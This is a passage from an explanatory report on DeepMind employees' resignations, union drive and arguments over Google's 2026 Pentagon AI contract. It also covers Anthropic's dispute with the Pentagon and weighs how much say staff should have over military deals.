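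He preferred one person to a group because, if several senior researchers threatened to leave together, Google could offer some of them large bonuses to stay. The others would not know who was still committed, and each might decide that leaving alone would achieve nothing. Dean was also a natural choice because he had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. The petition, with 250 signatures, was meant to show Dean that colleagues would back him.

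Turner met Dean for lunch on 17 March and brought a 25-page proposal for contracts that Google could offer instead. It ruled out selecting targets without human control and profiling people indiscriminately, but allowed uses such as missile defence. Google's chief scientist would appoint a seven-member review body, with two seats for Google Cloud. Pichai could overrule the body, but the company would have to disclose this to its AI staff in a yearly report. Turner capped any contract delay at ten days to make the idea easier to accept.

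Dean did not take up the suggestion that he lead this body. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy employees evaluate it. They referred him to members of their teams, who said he would not hear back for months. Google signed the Pentagon agreement before anyone had given him an assessment.

Turner's argument about hard-to-replace people is persuasive, but nobody is known to have tested it. A test would require someone like Dean to threaten to leave before Google signs. Turner inferred from the agreement's weak terms that Dean had made no such threat. The terms are equally consistent with a private threat that failed, so they cannot show how much influence Dean had.

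Dean left Google in August 2026, more than three months after the agreement. No public evidence ties his departure to it, as Turner acknowledged when he praised Dean for leaving. Turner knew of only one other person who had left over the agreement, René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android security.

Another resignation followed in October. Sofia Liguori had joined DeepMind as a research engineer in 2023 and worked on using AI to route power through electrical grids more efficiently. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she began to question her role when she learned about Nimbus. The day after Google announced the Pentagon agreement, she stopped work, taking sick leave and holiday. Six months later she resigned and sent colleagues a letter urging them to "stay human". She wrote that she no longer believed the technology would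 have "a net positive impact on society".

Liguori's objection was broader than Turner's. Turner wanted enforceable limits on military use but thought that refusing all classified contracts went too far. Liguori had come to believe that general-purpose AI was harmful in present conditions, so better contract terms would probably not have persuaded her to stay.

Her departure did not change either military contract, but it does seem to have led DeepMind to reconsider its employment contracts. She published DeepMind's employment agreement, which forbids researchers to disparage the company for the rest of their lives. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is now looking to amend existing contracts as a result. If it does, former employees will be able to criticise its military work more freely. A company can also make this concession easily, since it loses no customer.

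### The union drive at DeepMind

A union can organise collective action, so no single employee has to bear all the risk of a protest. If the union wins recognition, the employer must also negotiate with it, whereas Google could ignore a petition.

The first campaign for union recognition at Google's British offices had little to do with military contracts. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* cites the mass layoffs of 2023, repeated reorganisations, pay and the handling of grievances. Unite ran the campaign jointly with the Communication Workers Union (CWU), which has a branch for technology workers. The Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that decides disputes over union recognition, records an application from both unions concerning Google UK in its *CAC Outcome* (2025). The application had not led to recognition by May 2026, when Google said it had no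 recognised union in the UK.

DeepMind staff began a separate effort to unionize after Google removed the weapons and surveillance exclusions in February 2025. By April, about 300 of the lab's London employees were seeking to join the CWU, according to the Financial Times.

In May 2026, shortly after the Pentagon agreement, the CWU announced that 98% had voted to seek recognition in a ballot held only among its members at DeepMind. Published accounts do not give the number of voters. Union members can be expected to want their union recognised, so the result is weak evidence of what other staff want. Google told Nolan that there had been "no vote to unionize".

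The members wanted Google to stop the US Department of Defense and the Israeli military from using its AI. They also asked it to restore its commitment against AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. The 2024 signatories had requested a similar ethics body, but the three demands in their letter did not include a right to refuse. That right is much easier for Google to grant, because other employees could do the work.

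Google rejected voluntary recognition on 19 May but agreed to talks through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service. The Communication Workers Union welcomed the offer in *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) and predicted a formal ballot "in the coming months". Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) explains that British rules gave the two sides 20 working days to negotiate, or longer if both agreed. If the talks failed, the unions could turn to the Central Arbitration Committee.

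The CWU and Unite applied to the committee on 12 November, asking it to confirm that they have enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny summarises a report by WIRED, which saw the application. It covers about 1,000 employees in product-focused roles, or 1,200 according to Steinhorn. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, said management had left the talks to its human resources staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith and had listened to employees who wanted a union and those who did not.

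On 1 December Steinhorn described the vote as upcoming but gave no date, and there was no public sign that the committee had ordered a ballot. If the committee orders one, a majority of those voting would be enough for recognition. The organisers hope more than half of the eligible staff will vote.

In November Google agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its UK sites, including King's Cross in London. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to a new law that gives unions a right to enter workplaces, so the agreement is not a concession that DeepMind's staff won.

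### What legal recognition would cover

Even if the unions win a ballot, the law will not require Google to negotiate over its military contracts. Under the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, recognition imposed through the committee covers bargaining on pay, hours and holidays. The employer and the union can agree to discuss other subjects, but neither can force the other to.

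The unions know about this limit. Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, from the earlier campaign, asks employees to support bargaining on those three subjects. Google used almost the same words when it turned down the DeepMind request, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Steinhorn reports that DeepMind now argues that staff may not bargain over which contracts and technologies they work on. This seems right as a description of what the law can compel.

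Recognition could still help the organisers indirectly. Managers would have to meet the union regularly, and its representatives could raise military work even if Google refused to bargain over it. More employees might join once the union had an official role. The organisers told colleagues that they wanted "a say in how AI is developed and deployed", and they intend to demand that Google withdraw from its contracts with the US and Israeli militaries.

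A strike would be their strongest means of pressure, and it does not depend on recognition. In May the CWU spoke of "research strikes", in which employees would stop working on core products such as Gemini. Liguori told Steinhorn that AI companies "cannot afford strikes" because their models need continuous maintenance, but added that she was not saying a strike was close.

British law would also limit what a strike could be about. It protects unions from being sued over a strike only if the dispute is mainly about employment matters, such as working conditions, discipline or the allocation of work. A strike to make Google cancel a contract with a foreign army might well not be protected. A strike to let engineers refuse military projects without punishment would be more likely to qualify, because it concerns their own terms of employment.

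## Should staff have a say over military contracts?

Google could give its staff a say over military work in four ways. It could tell them who uses their technology, let individuals refuse to work on a project, consult staff before it signs a contract, or let staff veto a contract. The case for informing and consulting staff is fairly strong, and much stronger than the case for a veto.

### Four degrees of say

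According to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026), the open letter of April 2026 also called for full disclosure of Google's current Pentagon contracts and for a standing ethics board, with employees on it, to evaluate proposed military deals.

| Kind of say | What staff could do | Who has asked for it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Learn which militaries use their work, and on what terms | The signatories of the 2026 open letter |
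| A right to refuse | Stay out of a project while Google goes ahead with other people | The union's members at DeepMind |
| A voice | Argue for or against a contract before Google signs it | The signatories of the 2026 open letter |
| A veto | Stop Google from signing | The signatories of the 2024 letter, though perhaps not for themselves |

It is unclear whether the 2024 letter sought a say for staff over military contracts. Its signatories wanted a governance body that would prevent military clients from using DeepMind technology, but nothing in TIME's account suggests that employees would have sat on it. A panel of outside experts could have blocked every military sale without giving staff any more say than before.

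Published accounts also leave it unclear whether decisions by the union's proposed ethics body would bind Google. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that a "seat at the table" might mean a part in ethics reviews or deployment decisions, or even a place on Alphabet's board. Each of these would give staff a voice but not control, since even on the board the other directors could outvote one employee. The union also wants stronger protection for whistleblowers, according to Gizmodo, which would help information reach the public but would not give staff any power over a contract.

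### The case for a say

Some employees joined DeepMind because of its leaders' promises. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner recalls that DeepMind secured the 2014 condition and publicly pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. A researcher who turned down another job because of these commitments has a reasonable complaint when Google abandons them.

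Google could answer that it made the 2014 promise to DeepMind's founders and that anyone who dislikes the new policy can leave. That is a fair answer to staff who joined after Google dropped its published exclusions in February 2025, but less fair to those who had already spent years at the lab. Still, a broken promise usually entitles people to fair warning and a decent way out, but not to run the other party's business, so the argument based on Google's promise supports disclosure and a right to refuse more than a veto.

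Staff also understand the technology. Sofia Liguori, the engineer who resigned in October 2026, told Steinhorn that AI regulation cannot succeed unless workers have the power to speak, because they see the technology change before anyone else. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, for example, a DeepMind researcher told Nolan (2026) that models like Gemini are still too slow and too large to run inside a drone. He was more worried that Google was offering general-purpose models that nobody had trained or evaluated for military work.

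A minister or a sales manager could easily overlook how often a model mistakes a truck for a tank. But a researcher can know this without knowing how often tired human analysts make the same mistake, or what the laws of war require of a commander. DeepMind's staff have no special authority on whether a war is just, but they have a strong claim to be heard on whether a system is reliable enough.

The same researcher felt responsible for the results. He feared that people might use things he had worked to improve "with not enough oversight to harm people". Thousands of people improve Gemini, so each may bear only a tiny part of the responsibility for any particular use, but that is little comfort to someone who thinks the use is seriously wrong.

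A right to refuse military work works well for an engineer whom Google asks to help an army set up Google's software, but much less well for most of DeepMind's staff. A researcher who makes Gemini better at reasoning improves it for every customer, including the Pentagon, and can avoid contributing only by giving up work on Gemini. For these people, the terms on which Google sells the model matter more than their own assignments.

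Secrecy is another reason for concern. The signatories of the 2026 open letter warned that on classified networks harmful uses could occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". The Next Web explains that such networks are not connected to the public internet, so Google could not monitor or limit what the military did. Google also kept quiet about the agreement. Turner says the company never announced it internally and that he learned of it from a group chat at 11:45 pm. The researcher who spoke to Nolan said that an internal memo defended military partnerships without acknowledging the new contract, and that many colleagues did not know it existed.

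Legislators, inspectors and military lawyers also oversee classified work, and employees without security clearance could not review it. But Google could tell employees that a contract exists and what its main terms are without revealing any operation. OpenAI published part of its Pentagon contract. Refusing all classified work, as the open letter proposed, goes further than the problem requires, because it would also rule out helping a government defend its secret networks against hackers.

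Turner doubts that having a say matters much unless somebody has to act on it. He points out that Hassabis chose to build trust with Google's leaders so that he would be "at the table" when safety questions came up, and that Google still signed an agreement with no binding concessions. Turner admits that Hassabis may have averted something worse, but concludes that companies need binding contracts, independent auditors and review bodies that nobody can quietly dissolve, and eventually legislation. These would constrain Google's managers without giving its employees a veto.

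### The case against

Senior defence officials argue that the military should be free to use commercial AI in any legal situation, according to Quartz. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, should "cross the Rubicon" and let the department decide how to use the company's technology. There is a serious democratic argument for this view, because voters can remove a government whose defence policy they dislike but not the research staff of a private laboratory.

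The argument works best against employees who want to dictate policy. A government's authority over its army does not oblige an engineer to help, and a company can turn down a contract without changing the policy. The law can also lag behind the technology. Legal experts told Nolan that US agencies may lawfully buy personal data from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI, which could amount to mass surveillance. Most of DeepMind's London staff also presumably cannot vote in American or Israeli elections, so they have no democratic influence over the governments that would use their work.

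Another objection is that the protesters speak for very few people. Google told KQED that those organising against Project Nimbus "largely don't work at Google", and most people at the San Francisco protest in KQED's report were outsiders. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind's management initially argued during the union drive that unions were undemocratic. The objection has some weight, since about 95% of DeepMind's staff did not sign the 2024 letter.

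Nobody outside the company can tell what the 95% of staff who did not sign the letter thought. Press accounts quote organisers and resigning employees far more than colleagues who favour defence work. Some of those who did not sign may have supported the contracts, and others may have feared for their jobs. Laura Nolan, who left Google over Project Maven, told Fortune that the company later closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. A secret ballot of all staff would be much better evidence of their views than a petition. Such evidence would matter most for giving staff a collective veto, because one person's right to refuse military work does not depend on what the majority thinks.

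Managers also answer to the company's owners. Sundar Pichai came close to this argument in an April 2024 memo, *Building for our AI future*, which he sent a day after Google dismissed 28 employees over the Nimbus sit-ins (Fortune, 2024). He told staff that "this is a business" and not a place "to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". He did not mention shareholders, but *Google's Pichai Has No Time for an Employee Rebellion* (Lee, 2024) connected the memo with Wall Street pressure for lower costs and higher profits. *Google CEO's new memo on employee activism echoes progressive villain Coinbase* (Roberts, 2024) compared the memo to a 2020 rule at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, where several employees resigned after the chief executive told them to leave politics out of work.

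Pichai was entitled to stop people from occupying offices, but it is less clear that questions about Google's own customers count as politics in his sense. An employee who asks whether a sale breaks the company's published rules is talking about the business, and Pichai himself called open discussion "important to preserve". In the same memo, he moved all of Google's model-building teams into DeepMind so that other divisions could get their models from one place. He therefore made DeepMind's staff responsible for more of what Google sells while discouraging them from arguing about it.

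The owners' interests are still a good reason to reject a staff veto that the owners have not agreed to, but they are hardly a reason to keep staff uninformed. Owners can also agree to binding limits if they want something badly enough, as Google did in 2014 to buy DeepMind.

Hassabis and James Manyika defended the removal of the exclusions in 2025 by appealing to the security of democracies. Google now says it is "proud" to support national security alongside other AI companies, in a statement that Gizmodo quoted. A democracy facing a well-armed enemy probably does need capable AI, and a lab that refused all military work would leave others to supply it. But this argument does not settle which military uses a company should allow. Turner's proposal to Google, for example, allowed some and ruled out others.

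### Would a rival simply supply the AI?

Google can also argue, as Nolan notes, that other companies have accepted the Pentagon's terms. If a competitor will do the work anyway, refusing costs Google money and protects nobody. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 tested this argument.

Anthropic was willing to work with the military. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), it kept only two relevant prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude presented a supply chain risk, and on 6 March his department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

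The Pentagon quickly found other suppliers. OpenAI reached an agreement in February, and Google and several others accepted similar terms. In September the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project Google had left in 2018.

Anthropic lost a contract worth an estimated $200 million. 1789 Capital, an investment firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., dropped a planned investment of hundreds of millions of dollars. Turner says the designation also damaged Anthropic's business with other companies.

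Courts have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled against the government in California, finding that officials had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising them. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a related designation by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in her dissent that the law did not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a risk of this kind.

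Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to reconsider, arguing that the ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November, before the court had announced a decision, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that all its judges would probably rehear the case. Morse based the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

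The argument about rivals was right about supply, because one company's refusal did not deprive the Pentagon of AI for long. It is a weaker reason to accept whatever terms the Pentagon offers, because staff who cannot stop a sale may still be able to improve its terms. OpenAI's contract prompted dissent among its employees, a customer boycott and at least one senior resignation. Sam Altman, its chief executive, then apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI seemed to have given some contractual guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance, whereas Google had not. He also read Google's contract as obliging the company to remove technical safeguards that blocked a lawful government use.

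Anthropic's experience also gives Google's managers a stronger argument against a veto. A government that treats a supplier's restrictions as a security risk might do the same with employees' power to withdraw a model during a war. This is a good reason for Google to consult staff before signing a contract, while it can still decline or negotiate.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a group of DeepMind researchers wants to build software that helps a democracy under attack detect incoming drones, and management refuses because it fears bad publicity. If expertise and responsibility entitle staff to a voice, these researchers should have one too. They should be able to learn why management refused and to argue against the decision. But they are not entitled to the project, because a right to refuse work does not imply a right to make an employer offer it. Colleagues who joined because of the 2014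 condition would also have a strong reason to object to it. Some employees may have been in the researchers' position when Google withdrew from a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review, although none is known to have complained.

Suppose a defence ministry wants Gemini only to find weaknesses in its own computer networks, and 5% of the staff object to any military customer. Google's 2018 AI Principles expressly allowed this kind of work, but the governance body proposed in the 2024 letter would have had to block it. Giving the objectors a veto would let about 200 people overrule 3,800, some of whom may believe just as sincerely that the work would save lives. Google should hear the objectors' case and let them stay off the project, and then it could reasonably sign the contract.

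The staff would have a much stronger case if the contract allowed "any lawful purpose", because the ministry would then not be limited to defensive uses. A clause limiting the ministry to protecting its own networks would address that concern if Google could check that the ministry complied.
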